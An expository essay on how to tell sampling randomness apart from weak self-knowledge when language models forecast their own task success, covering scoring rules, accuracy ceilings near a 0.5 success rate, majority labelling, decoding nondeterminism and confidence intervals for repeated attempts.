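# Telling sampling randomness from poor self-knowledge when a language model predicts its own success

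## Success rates, self-predictions and the boundary of what a model can do

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. Researchers sometimes ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task before it tries, then compare the answer with the result. This tests self-knowledge only in the sense of checking whether the model's statements about its abilities carry any information about them. The same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so a wrong forecast can come from a wrong estimate of the model's ability or from chance in the one run that was graded, and a single result isn't enough to tell which.

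### Why one task can go both ways

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called the temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, while raising it gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities, so a small early difference, such as a preference for one algorithm over another, can change the rest of the solution. Developers can turn this randomness off but mostly keep it, and Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that modern models typically perform better with it.

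A model's repeated answers to the same question can differ in correctness, though sometimes they differ only in wording. Yang and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. Among the questions where one sampled answer was wrong, the share of correct answers over many samples ranged from 0 to 1, so a single failure was very weak evidence of how the model would usually do on that question.

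An attempt is one sampled run of a model on a task, which ends in success or failure. The success rate, written p, is the probability that an attempt at a given task succeeds when the model, prompt, temperature, tools and budget are fixed. Yang and colleagues call it "expected accuracy" and define it as the frequency of correct answers over an unlimited number of samples, so in practice researchers can only estimate it. A self-prediction, written q, is the probability of success that a model states for itself, normally before the attempt. The success boundary is the set of tasks whose success rate is well away from both 0 and 1. The worked examples use the range from 0.25 to 0.75, but the exact limits don't matter.

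Researchers obtain self-predictions in different ways. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them perform the task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, the model is given only the task instruction and states its probability of success five times. The self-prediction is the mean of the five. Averaging is sensible because a self-prediction is itself sampled text and can vary from one request to the next. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a more unusual method, in which the model is given the correct answer and estimates the probability that its own answer would have matched. In one example, on a question from a social bias test, all five sampled answers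 picked the same wrong option. The best available estimate of the success rate on that question is 0, and a model with good self-knowledge would state a probability close to 0.

### What the scores measure

In an invented example used throughout, a model faces 100 tasks: 40 easy ones with a success rate of 0.95, 20 boundary tasks with a rate of 0.5, and 40 hard ones with a rate of 0.05. Three forecasters predict its success, each representing a way the model might predict its own success.

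| Tasks | Number | Success rate | Informed forecaster | Constant forecaster | Overclaiming forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Boundary | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The most common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over cases. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the attempt succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

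Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequency of success among the cases that received them. If a model gives ten tasks a probability of 0.7 each and solves seven of them, those predictions are well calibrated. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank successes above failures, whatever their absolute level. A model that gives 0.9 to a task it goes on to solve and 0.8 to one it goes on to fail has ranked the pair correctly, even if both numbers are much too high. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so that guessing gives 0.5. Barkan and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier on the Python tasks. Every model overestimated its average success, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

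The base rate is the share of attempts that succeed across a given set of tasks. If 30 attempts out of 100 succeed, the base rate is 0.3, and a forecaster who states 0.3 every time will be calibrated but won't distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail. The base rate is easy to confuse with the success rate, which describes a single task. In the invented example the base rate is 0.5, because one attempt at each task yields on average 38 successes on the easy tasks, 10 on the boundary tasks and 2 on the hard ones. Only a fifth of the tasks have a success rate near 0.5.

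### Three ways to look bad at the boundary

Predictions scored separately for easy, boundary and hard tasks will tend to look worst on boundary tasks, even when the forecaster's knowledge is perfect. The informed forecaster always states the exact success rate. On an easy task with a success rate of 0.95, its Brier score is 0.0025 in nineteen cases out of twenty and 0.9025 in the twentieth, for an average of 0.0475. On a boundary task with a success rate of 0.5, its score is always 0.25, which is more than five times as bad. Yes-or-no predictions show the same pattern, because nobody can expect to be right more than half the time on a task with a success rate of one half.

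So some of the errors may come from chance in the outcome, which would remain even if the model's estimate of its success rate were exact.

Alternatively, the model may estimate its success rate with the same limited precision whatever the true rate is. Suppose its estimates are uniformly distributed within 0.2 of the true rate. When the true rate is 0.8, the estimate lies between 0.6 and 1, so the model always judges correctly that it is more likely to succeed than to fail. When the true rate is 0.55, the estimate lies between 0.35 and 0.75, and it falls below one half three times in eight. The average error is 0.1 in both cases, but the model misjudges more often in the second because the true rate is closer to the threshold chosen for the question.

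The estimate may also really be less accurate near the boundary, which is what people usually mean by a failure of self-knowledge. The overclaiming forecaster is built to state the exact success rate on easy and hard tasks, but 0.95 on boundary tasks, where the true rate is 0.5. A model might come to do this because very easy and very hard tasks often have recognisable features, while success on a task in between may depend on details that only come up during the work. That is a conjecture, and it needs evidence that the other two sources could not have produced.

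Large estimation errors can also occur away from the boundary. Yang and colleagues compared self-predictions with success rates measured over 100 samples per question, which removes most of the sampling randomness from the comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the probabilities stated by the model Qwen3-8B had an average squared error of 0.47. Numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have had a lower error, 0.31. By their formula, this random-guess error equals one third minus the average of p(1−p) over the questions, where p is the success rate on a question. That average is therefore about 0.02, which means that at most about one question in eight can have a success rate between 0.25 and 0.75. Nearly all of this model's error therefore came from questions that it got wrong almost every time or right almost every time.

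### The margin for error

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defended a margin-for-error principle, which says that one knows a condition holds only if it also holds in very similar cases. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) gives the example of someone looking from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. The viewer cannot tell neighbouring positions apart, and can know only that the hand is within a certain distance, say five minutes, of where it actually points. The viewer can therefore know at ten past four that it is after four, but not at two minutes past, because for all they can tell the hand is just short of the hour. The same problem can arise when a model's success rate is near one half. A model with a rate of 0.52 may be unable to know that it is more likely to succeed than to fail, since a rate of 0.49 is too similar to rule out.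 A model with a rate of 0.9 does not have this problem, because rates similar to its own are also well above one half.

The condition here is which side of the threshold the rate lies on. The principle has no bearing on how a chance event turns out. Someone who knows for certain that a coin is fair has no margin-for-error problem about the coin but still cannot predict the toss. Williamson (2009) makes a related distinction in *Probability and Danger*. He describes safety, roughly the requirement that a belief could not easily have been mistaken, as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it depends on whether error occurs in some close case, which is different from whether the chance of error is small. The viewer's margin in the clock example is the same all the way round the dial, which matches the model with uniform precision. Nothing in the example suggests that eyesight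 gets worse near four o'clock, so the principle does not support the idea that a model's estimates get worse near one half.

The scope of the principle is disputed. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, explains that he used limits on powers of discrimination to motivate it. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, reports the objection that "holds in all very similar cases" is too strong, and that knowledge requires only the absence of false belief in such cases. Someone who stopped believing a claim exactly when it became false could meet this weaker requirement right up to that point. Srinivasan still defends the principle, relying in part on the empirical assumption that people's beliefs do not stop so precisely. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the same is true of a language model's stated probabilities.

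Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, raises a problem that may apply more directly here, which is that Williamson's argument fails where the relevant quantity has the same value in all the close cases. The success rate of a given model on a given task under given settings seems to be such a quantity, unless slightly different tasks or prompts count as close. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, doubts that the argument carries over straightforwardly from knowledge to belief. Given these objections, the principle is useful for picturing the uniform-precision case but is a weak basis for predicting what any particular model will do.

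### Who needs the distinction

Anyone deciding whether to let an AI agent attempt a task needs to distinguish sampling randomness from poor self-knowledge, because the remedies differ. If success earns one dollar and failure costs three, an attempt makes money on average only when the success rate is above 0.75. The informed forecaster declines all 20 boundary tasks, while the overclaiming forecaster accepts them and loses an average of one dollar on each. A better estimate would prevent that loss, but it wouldn't make the outcomes less random. To deal with the randomness, the person in charge needs a more reliable agent, a way to check the work, or a budget for second tries.

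Barkan and colleagues offered language models coding contracts that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure, with a base rate of success of one half. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. A model that could predict its success perfectly would earn 0.50 dollars per contract on average. Self-knowledge could achieve this if half the contracts were certain successes and half were certain failures. If every contract instead had a success rate of exactly one half, the base rate would be the same, but even a model that knew its success rates exactly would earn nothing on average.

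The distinction also matters for claims that models lack self-knowledge. Some of the evidence for these claims already accounts for luck. Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence by comparing average predictions with average success over more than a thousand tasks, enough for good and bad luck to largely cancel. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own rates on sets of evaluation questions. Even when they could see the exact questions, their predictions correlated with the measured rates at only 0.24, less than a third of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. An outside model given a model's measured record also predicted that model's rates better than the model itself did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). These results are fair evidence of weak self-knowledge in general, but they don't show whether self-knowledge is any weaker on tasks that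 a model solves only some of the time.

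## Why yes-or-no predictions cannot settle the matter

The simplest test of self-knowledge is to ask a model whether it will succeed at a task, run the task, and count how often the prediction was right. Researchers still score models this way. On a set of expert-level questions, *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of awareness in language models, counts a self-assessment as accurate if the model predicts "yes" and then answers correctly, or predicts "no" and then fails. The highest score a forecaster can expect depends on the tasks, and near the success boundary it is low enough that good and bad forecasters can both reach it.

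### The ceiling on accuracy

Take a task with success rate p, and a forecaster who answers yes with probability a and has no information about how this particular attempt will turn out. The forecaster is right after a yes followed by a success or a no followed by a failure, so

accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + a(2p − 1).

When a task's success rate p is above one half, accuracy rises with the share of yes answers, so the best policy is always to answer yes. When p is below one half, the best policy is always to answer no. The highest possible accuracy is therefore max(p, 1 − p), which is 0.95 when p is 0.95 or 0.05, 0.75 at the edges of the boundary region (p = 0.25 or 0.75), and 0.5 in the middle (p = 0.5). Mixing yes and no answers does not help. If a forecaster knows that p is 0.7 and answers yes 70% of the time, it is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answers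 yes.

The same formula implies that predicting the less likely outcome lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which is 90 percentage points when the success rate p is 0.95 but only 10 points when it is 0.55. When p is exactly 0.5, every forecaster has an expected accuracy of 50%, including one who tosses a coin.

In the invented example, if a stated probability of 0.5 or more counts as a yes, the three forecasters have these expected accuracies:

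| Forecaster | Easy (40 tasks) | Boundary (20 tasks) | Hard (40 tasks) | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 95% | 50% | 95% | 86% |
| Constant | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Overclaiming | 95% | 50% | 95% | 86% |

The informed forecaster knows every success rate exactly, and the overclaiming forecaster is wrong by 0.45 on every boundary task, but their results are identical, dropping from 95% to 50% at the boundary. A researcher who took that drop as a sign of failing self-knowledge would be right about the overclaiming forecaster and wrong about the informed one, and could not tell from the data which was which. The test can still detect the constant forecaster, but only through the hard tasks, where a yes is nearly always wrong.

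Repeating the test doesn't help with this. *AwarenessBench* samples each question five times and reports the mean accuracy to reduce the effect of randomness. In the invented example, going from one attempt per task to five would cut the standard deviation of the total score from about 3.0 percentage points to 1.3. But both forecasters would still average around 86%, so the more precise score wouldn't distinguish them.

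### Taking the majority of several attempts

A more promising fix is to have the model predict whether most of several attempts at a task will succeed. The researcher then runs the task several times and checks the yes-or-no prediction against the majority result. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* uses majority answers this way for one of its tasks. The method works very well when a task is either easy or hard for the model. With a success rate of 0.95, most of five attempts succeed 99.9% of the time, so chance failures almost never change the majority result.

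Labeling a question by the majority result of repeated attempts works badly when the success rate is near one half. At a rate of 0.55, five attempts produce a majority of successes only about 59% of the time, hardly better than a single attempt. A hundred attempts raise this to about 82%, with ties about 5% of the time and a majority of failures the other 13%. Getting the label right 95% of the time takes roughly 270 attempts, and about 6,800 at a rate of 0.51. At exactly one half, no number of attempts is enough, because a majority of successes and a majority of failures are equally likely.

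Majority labels therefore remove most of the randomness on easy and hard tasks, which had little to begin with, but leave most of it on boundary tasks. With labels based on five attempts, the informed forecaster's accuracy rises to 99.9% on easy and hard tasks and stays at 50% on boundary tasks. The gap between boundary tasks and the rest grows from 45 points to 50, so a forecaster with perfect self-knowledge looks slightly worse at the boundary by comparison than it did before. The overclaiming forecaster gets exactly the same numbers, and both now score about 90% overall.

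Even with unlimited attempts, the label would show only whether the success rate is above or below one half. Suppose the boundary tasks had a success rate of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the researcher ran each of them a million times. The label would then be "success" on all of them, and the overclaiming forecaster, still stating 0.95, would be scored as correct every time even though its estimate was 0.40 too high.

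### Known, unknown and discarded

Some researchers use a stricter cut-off than a bare majority to separate questions a model can answer from those it can't. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, sorted questions this way to train models to decline those they would otherwise get wrong. They sampled ten answers to each question, labelled it "known" if at least seven were correct and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong, and dropped the rest.

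The gap between the cut-offs makes it rare for a question to land in the wrong set. A question with a success rate of 0.7 has a 65% chance of being classed as known, a 34% chance of being dropped and a 1% chance of being classed as unknown. This seems a sensible design for training, and Yang, Qiu and colleagues report that their method helped across a range of cut-offs.

However, the design discards most of the evidence for testing self-knowledge near the boundary. A question with a success rate of 0.5 has a 66% chance of being dropped, and otherwise it is equally likely to be labeled known or unknown. Of the 20 boundary tasks in the invented example, about 13 would be dropped and three or four would join each set. The remaining tasks would differ from the dropped ones only in their luck over ten samples, so a model's disagreement with their labels would not be evidence against its self-knowledge.

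Adding more categories creates more borders for tasks to fall on. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) sorts questions into four levels of difficulty by how often a model succeeds when the prompt includes randomly chosen worked examples. The variation comes from the examples, but the problem with cut-offs is the same. A classifier trained to predict the level was right on 48.5% to 88.7% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The paper attributes this spread to some borders between neighbouring levels being more ambiguous than others, though the mix of levels also differed a good deal between datasets.

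The position of the cut-off can matter too. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) examines methods that fit a threshold to a confidence signal, such as the model's token probabilities, and treat questions that score below it as unknown. Some fitted thresholds were as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly every question, and others as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly all. Replacing the extreme values with 0.5 made the methods more consistent. Although these thresholds applied to confidence, not success rates, they show how much a claim about what a model "knows" can depend on the choice of cut-off.

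### Greedy decoding and fixed seeds

One might object that the randomness is optional. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so there is no draw. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the draw and fix the random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so that the draws come out the same every time. Either way, each task seems to have only one possible outcome. The success rate would then be 0 or 1, max(p, 1 − p) would be 1, and a model that knew itself well enough could be right every time.

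In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same output for the same prompt. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which differed in the type and number of processors and in how many requests the system handled together. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. This happens because computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one ranks first. In one pair of runs, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

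A user who changes nothing can still see such differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation for a given batch of requests may be perfectly repeatable, but a server groups each request with whatever else has arrived, and the grouping affects the order of the additions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in batches of identical copies. The output from a batch of 8 differed from the output of the prompt run alone starting at the 58th token, while the outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched it. This shows that batch size can change the output, but one prompt can't show how often. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. That is consistent with near-ties between tokens causing the differences, although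 which token wins a near-tie needn't decide whether the whole task succeeds.

Engineers can fix this variation, so it does not defeat the objection. Yuan and colleagues found almost no variation when they used the more precise 32-bit format, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems whose specially written low-level code gives identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches. So suppose the researcher has removed the variation and each outcome is determinate.

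A researcher who fixes the seed measures only one of the many paths the model could have taken. On a boundary task in the invented example, half of all seeds lead to success. Under one seed, the model succeeds on some of the 20 tasks and fails on the others, and another seed gives a different split. A forecaster who happened to match the first split has only an even chance of being right on each task under the second. People who use a model with ordinary sampling get a fresh draw each time, so they need to know how the model does over many draws.

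Knowing for certain whether one sampled answer is correct is still a poor guide to the model's chance of success. Yang and colleagues tested how well an imaginary forecaster with this knowledge would predict the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed on each of 500 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the average squared error was 0.154. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity had an error of 0.013. It was far from perfect, but it was trained to estimate the model's success rate rather than the result of a single attempt.

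A second problem with the objection is that the model has no access to its seed, which is used only by the software that draws the tokens and not in the network's own calculation. Putting the seed in the prompt would hardly help, since the model would have to work out both the generator's output and its own future probabilities before starting the task. Fixing the seed is like tossing a coin and covering it with a hand. The result no longer depends on chance, but someone guessing it will still be right half the time.

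The objection holds in one case. If a company runs a model with greedy decoding on a fully repeatable system, every user who sends the same prompt gets the same path, so that path is how the model behaves in use. The success rate on each task is then 0 or 1, and the ceiling on accuracy is 1. For most other purposes, Yuan and colleagues' advice seems right. They recommend using random sampling, running the model several times and reporting the average with error bars, if there is enough computing power.

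### What a wrong answer costs

When the stakes are equal, a model that cannot predict whether it will succeed at its boundary tasks usually loses little by choosing wrongly whether to attempt them. Suppose success earns one dollar, failure costs one dollar and declining the task earns nothing. At a success rate of p, an attempt is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. This is zero when p is 0.5, so accepting and declining are equally good. Wrongly declining a task at 0.55 costs 10 cents on average, as does wrongly accepting one at 0.45. In the invented example, the informed and overclaiming forecasters both expect to earn 36 dollars, all of it from the easy tasks. If the informed forecaster declines the 20 boundary tasks, the overclaiming one still attempts them, which adds a standard deviation of about 4.50 dollars to its result but doesn't change the average.

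These amounts equal the accuracy losses calculated earlier, |2p − 1| in both cases. But a mistake is cheap only when the success rate is close to one half. Declining a task with a success rate of 0.75, which is still within the boundary region as defined here, gives up 50 cents.

The coding contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered to models had these equal stakes, and the mistakes behind the models' poor profits were not cheap. Each contract was equally likely to come from a pool of 271 tasks that every model then under test had solved or a pool of 193 that every one of them had failed, which gave it a 50% chance of success. Few of the tasks are likely to have had a success rate near one half for any given model, so a model that accepted a contract from the second pool usually took an expected loss of most of a dollar.

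Unequal stakes move the threshold. If success earns G and failure loses L, an attempt with success probability p is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(G + L). With the stakes of the earlier example, a gain of one dollar and a loss of three, the threshold is 0.75, and accepting the boundary tasks cuts the overclaiming forecaster's expected earnings to 12 dollars, against 32 for the informed one. Mistakes now lose little money only on tasks where p is near 0.75. With the stakes reversed, a gain of three dollars and a loss of one, the threshold is 0.25, and the overclaiming forecaster is right to accept every boundary task, though for the wrong reason.

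Attitudes to risk also affect the threshold for accepting a task. If losing a dollar matters twice as much to someone as gaining one, the threshold under equal stakes is two thirds, so declining a task with a success rate of 0.6 is not a mistake. Barkan and colleagues inferred from the models' choices that all of them were at least somewhat risk-averse. A model that declines a task is therefore not necessarily predicting that it will fail.

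Changing the threshold can also make yes-or-no questions more informative. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) prompts a model to answer only if its probability of being correct is above a stated number, and otherwise to say it doesn't know. On a boundary task, the overclaiming forecaster would go ahead at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, while the informed forecaster would decline at all of them. A series of such questions narrows down a forecaster's probability estimate, although asking for the number directly is quicker. The researcher still needs to estimate the actual success rate to find out which forecaster is right.

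## Measuring a model's success rate on each task

A researcher measures a model's success rate on a task by having the model attempt it many times under the same conditions and counting the successes. Keeping the conditions the same is harder than counting the successes, and running enough attempts can be expensive.

### The procedure

The success rate is defined for an exact model version, prompt, temperature, set of tools and token budget (the most text the model may produce), so the researcher fixes these first. The grader, the person or program that marks each attempt, must also stay the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats the success probability as relative to both the agent and the grader. The model's self-prediction must be about the same conditions. If a researcher asks a model about a programming task without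 mentioning that it will be able to run its code, a low prediction may be correct for attempting the task without running code.

The model then makes k attempts, each from a fresh start with new random draws. The researcher divides the number of successes by k to get the measured rate, and reports it with an interval that shows how far off it could be.

Some of the randomness may come from outside the model. In some agent tests, a second program plays the customer and replies differently each time. Milletarì and Kundu count this variation as part of the success probability, which makes sense if the agent's eventual users vary in the same way.

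### How many attempts

If the true success rate is p, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/k),

and about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. The error is largest at p = 0.5, so boundary tasks need the most attempts. Halving the error takes four times as many.

| Attempts | 95% half-width at p = 0.5 | Simple interval if every attempt succeeds | Wilson interval if every attempt succeeds |
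|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 1 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

The number of attempts needed per task depends on the size of the error the researcher wants to detect. On a boundary task in the invented example, ten attempts are usually enough to show whether the informed forecaster (0.5) or the overclaiming one (0.95) is right. A success rate of 0.5 produces seven or fewer successes about 95% of the time, while a rate of 0.95 does so only about 1% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to separate a forecaster who states 0.5 from one who states 0.6.

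The simple interval, also called the Wald interval, uses the measured rate in the standard error formula in place of the unknown true rate. This works tolerably in the middle of the range but badly near 0 and 1. If every attempt succeeds, the measured rate is 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point. On an easy task with a success rate of 0.95, this happens in 60% of sets of ten attempts, and the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time.

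The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error separately for each candidate rate, and it includes every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured one. Writing m for the measured rate and z for 1.96, its ends are

(m + z²/2k ± z√(m(1 − m)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k).

For the same easy task and ten attempts, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 91% of the time, which is below the intended 95% but near the interval's lowest coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lowest coverage of 89%, for 11 observations and a true rate of 0.95, and finds that coverage is mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the intended level. The Clopper-Pearson interval almost always reaches 95% coverage but is somewhat wider.

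The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, does not solve the problem, because resampling ten successes out of ten always produces ten successes. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no observations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time and Wilson intervals 96%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small evaluations.

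### Repeated samples as a yardstick for self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and called the fraction correct the "ground truth" probability that the model knows the answer. They then trained models to predict this probability. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which preserved the success rate. Their 52-billion-parameter model's predictions on new trivia questions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

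To compute the AUROC, Kadavath and colleagues labelled each question as known or unknown by cutting the measured rate at 0.5, so sampling randomness can again give questions near the cut-off the wrong label. With 30 answers per question, the 95% confidence interval around a measured rate near 0.5 extends about 0.18 on either side. They also trained the model to make these predictions, so the results show what a model can learn about its own success rates, which may be more than a model without that training can state when asked.

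Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA. They compared how often a model gave its most frequent answer with whether that answer was correct. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the two were roughly equal. But the frequency of the most frequent answer measures consistency, which can be very different from the success rate. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90 times out of 100 and never gives the right one has a frequency of 0.9 and a success rate of 0. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence along with an answer and found that the models consistently overstated it. This test compared confidence with the correctness of that answer, not with the model's success rate on the question.

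Yang and colleagues later used each question's measured success rate as the prediction target. To choose the number of samples, they started from the half-width formula, which at p = 0.5 gives k = 0.96/ε² for a half-width of ε, or 96 attempts for a half-width of 0.10. They used this only as a guide because the simple interval is unreliable near 0 and 1. To test the choice, they drew 200 answers per question, took random subsets of between 10 and 190, and recomputed the scores of several prediction methods 1,000 times for each size. In most cases the scores and the ranking of the methods were steady by 100 answers, and often sooner. They chose 100, twice as many as earlier work had used to compute the rates it treated as true.

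The test slightly understates sampling variation, because two subsets of the same 200 answers share many of them and so differ less than fresh samples would. Still, 100 answers per question seem ample for comparing prediction methods over hundreds of questions, where errors in individual rates largely average out. They are less adequate for a single question, where a measured rate of 0.5 is still compatible with a true rate of 0.41 or 0.59.

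### Whether a rate carries over to another temperature

A researcher who has run 100 attempts per question would like to reuse the results when the settings change. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is possible when the temperature changes, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b (another fairly small open model) on TriviaQA, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general exam questions (MMLU). They measured success rates at each model's recommended temperature, half that temperature and a quarter of it.

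Lowering the temperature below the recommended setting changed the average success rate on each dataset by at most 1.2 percentage points. The rank correlation between questions' success rates at the recommended and lower temperatures ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, where 1 means the order stayed the same. The lowest correlations came from the school mathematics problems. The models solved nearly all of these nearly every time, so a tiny change in a question's success rate could move it far up or down the order.

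The average success rate can stay nearly the same while rates on individual questions change. For gpt-oss-20b on trivia, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.25 changed the average rate by 0.6 points, but the mean squared change per question was 0.021. Chance in two sets of 100 attempts could account for at most 0.005 of that, which is the amount expected if every question had a rate of 0.5. The rest implies that a typical question's true rate shifted by 0.13 or more. Many questions had rates near 0 or 1 and little room to change, so the shifts on questions with intermediate rates were probably larger.

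These results justify reusing a dataset's average success rate at a lower temperature and, with more caution, the rough order of its questions, but not the rate for a single question, especially near the boundary. Yang and colleagues did not test temperatures above the recommended one or long agent tasks. Changing the prompt, tools or token budget could also matter much more than changing the temperature.

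### What else looks like sampling randomness

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that such graders can disagree with each other, and even with themselves when asked twice about the same answer. It cites studies in which machine grading was only 85% accurate on popular datasets. If a grader gives the wrong verdict at random on 15% of attempts, the measured success rate tends towards 0.15 + 0.7p, where p is the true rate. A true rate of 0.95 would be measured as about 0.82 and 0.05 as about 0.19, while 0.5 would stay the same. A model that knew its true success rate on each task would therefore look overconfident on easy tasks and underconfident on hard ones. More attempts would make the wrong rates look more certain without correcting them.

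If the researcher knows the error rates, they can solve the formula for p. Grading the same output several times reveals inconsistent grading, but a person has to check the grades to find mistakes the grader makes every time. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. They also estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradicted each other. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that always answers correctly gets a measured rate of 0.

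**Several acceptable answers.** When a question has several correct answers, a model can answer it differently each time and still be right. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 answers, 18 were correct, but they were split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and a confidence measure based on agreement was 0.3. On their benchmark, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on questions with six, while its agreement-based confidence fell from 51% to 36%. A researcher should therefore measure the success rate by how many answers are correct, even if they differ from one another.

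A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model could get right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random. The correct self-prediction for a model that guesses this way is still about 0.75.

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) ran ten model set-ups ten times on each of 2,787 competition mathematics problems and recorded whether each run ended correctly, ended incorrectly or reached the token limit. On one problem, Qwen3-8B answered correctly after 1,478 tokens in one run, answered incorrectly after 3,032 in another, and was still calculating at the limit of 4,096 in a third. The weaker set-ups mostly failed by giving wrong answers. The stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens, although the one with the highest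 success rate rarely reached the limit.

If the token budget is one of the fixed conditions, a run that exhausts it before finishing counts as a failure. Dropping these runs measures accuracy among finished runs instead of the success rate. If 50 attempts out of 100 end correctly, 10 end incorrectly and 40 run out of tokens, the success rate is 0.50, but accuracy among finished runs is 0.83. A model that predicts 0.83 may still have judged its ability well if the question didn't mention the limit.

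The standard error formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent once the success rate is known. A cache that returns stored answers breaks this assumption completely, since all 100 attempts may be copies of one answer. A cache that stores only the processing of the prompt should be harmless, because the model still samples each answer afresh. When attempts share a conversation, the model can repeat earlier mistakes, and an agent may find files left over from an earlier run. If the results of any two of k attempts have a correlation of r, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (k − 1)r times what the formula implies. With 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is nearly 11 times as large, so the estimate is about as precise as one from nine independent attempts.

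### Pooling when attempts are expensive

Making a hundred attempts is practical for a trivia question but may not be for a long software task. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, gave three recent frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5) three attempts per task. Three successes out of three give a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 1, which includes much of the boundary region. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, allowed eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, between 11 and 19 tasks, depending on the model, had at least one success and one failure. These tasks were not all near the boundary, since even a task with a success rate of 0.95 has a one in three chance of at least one failure in eight attempts.

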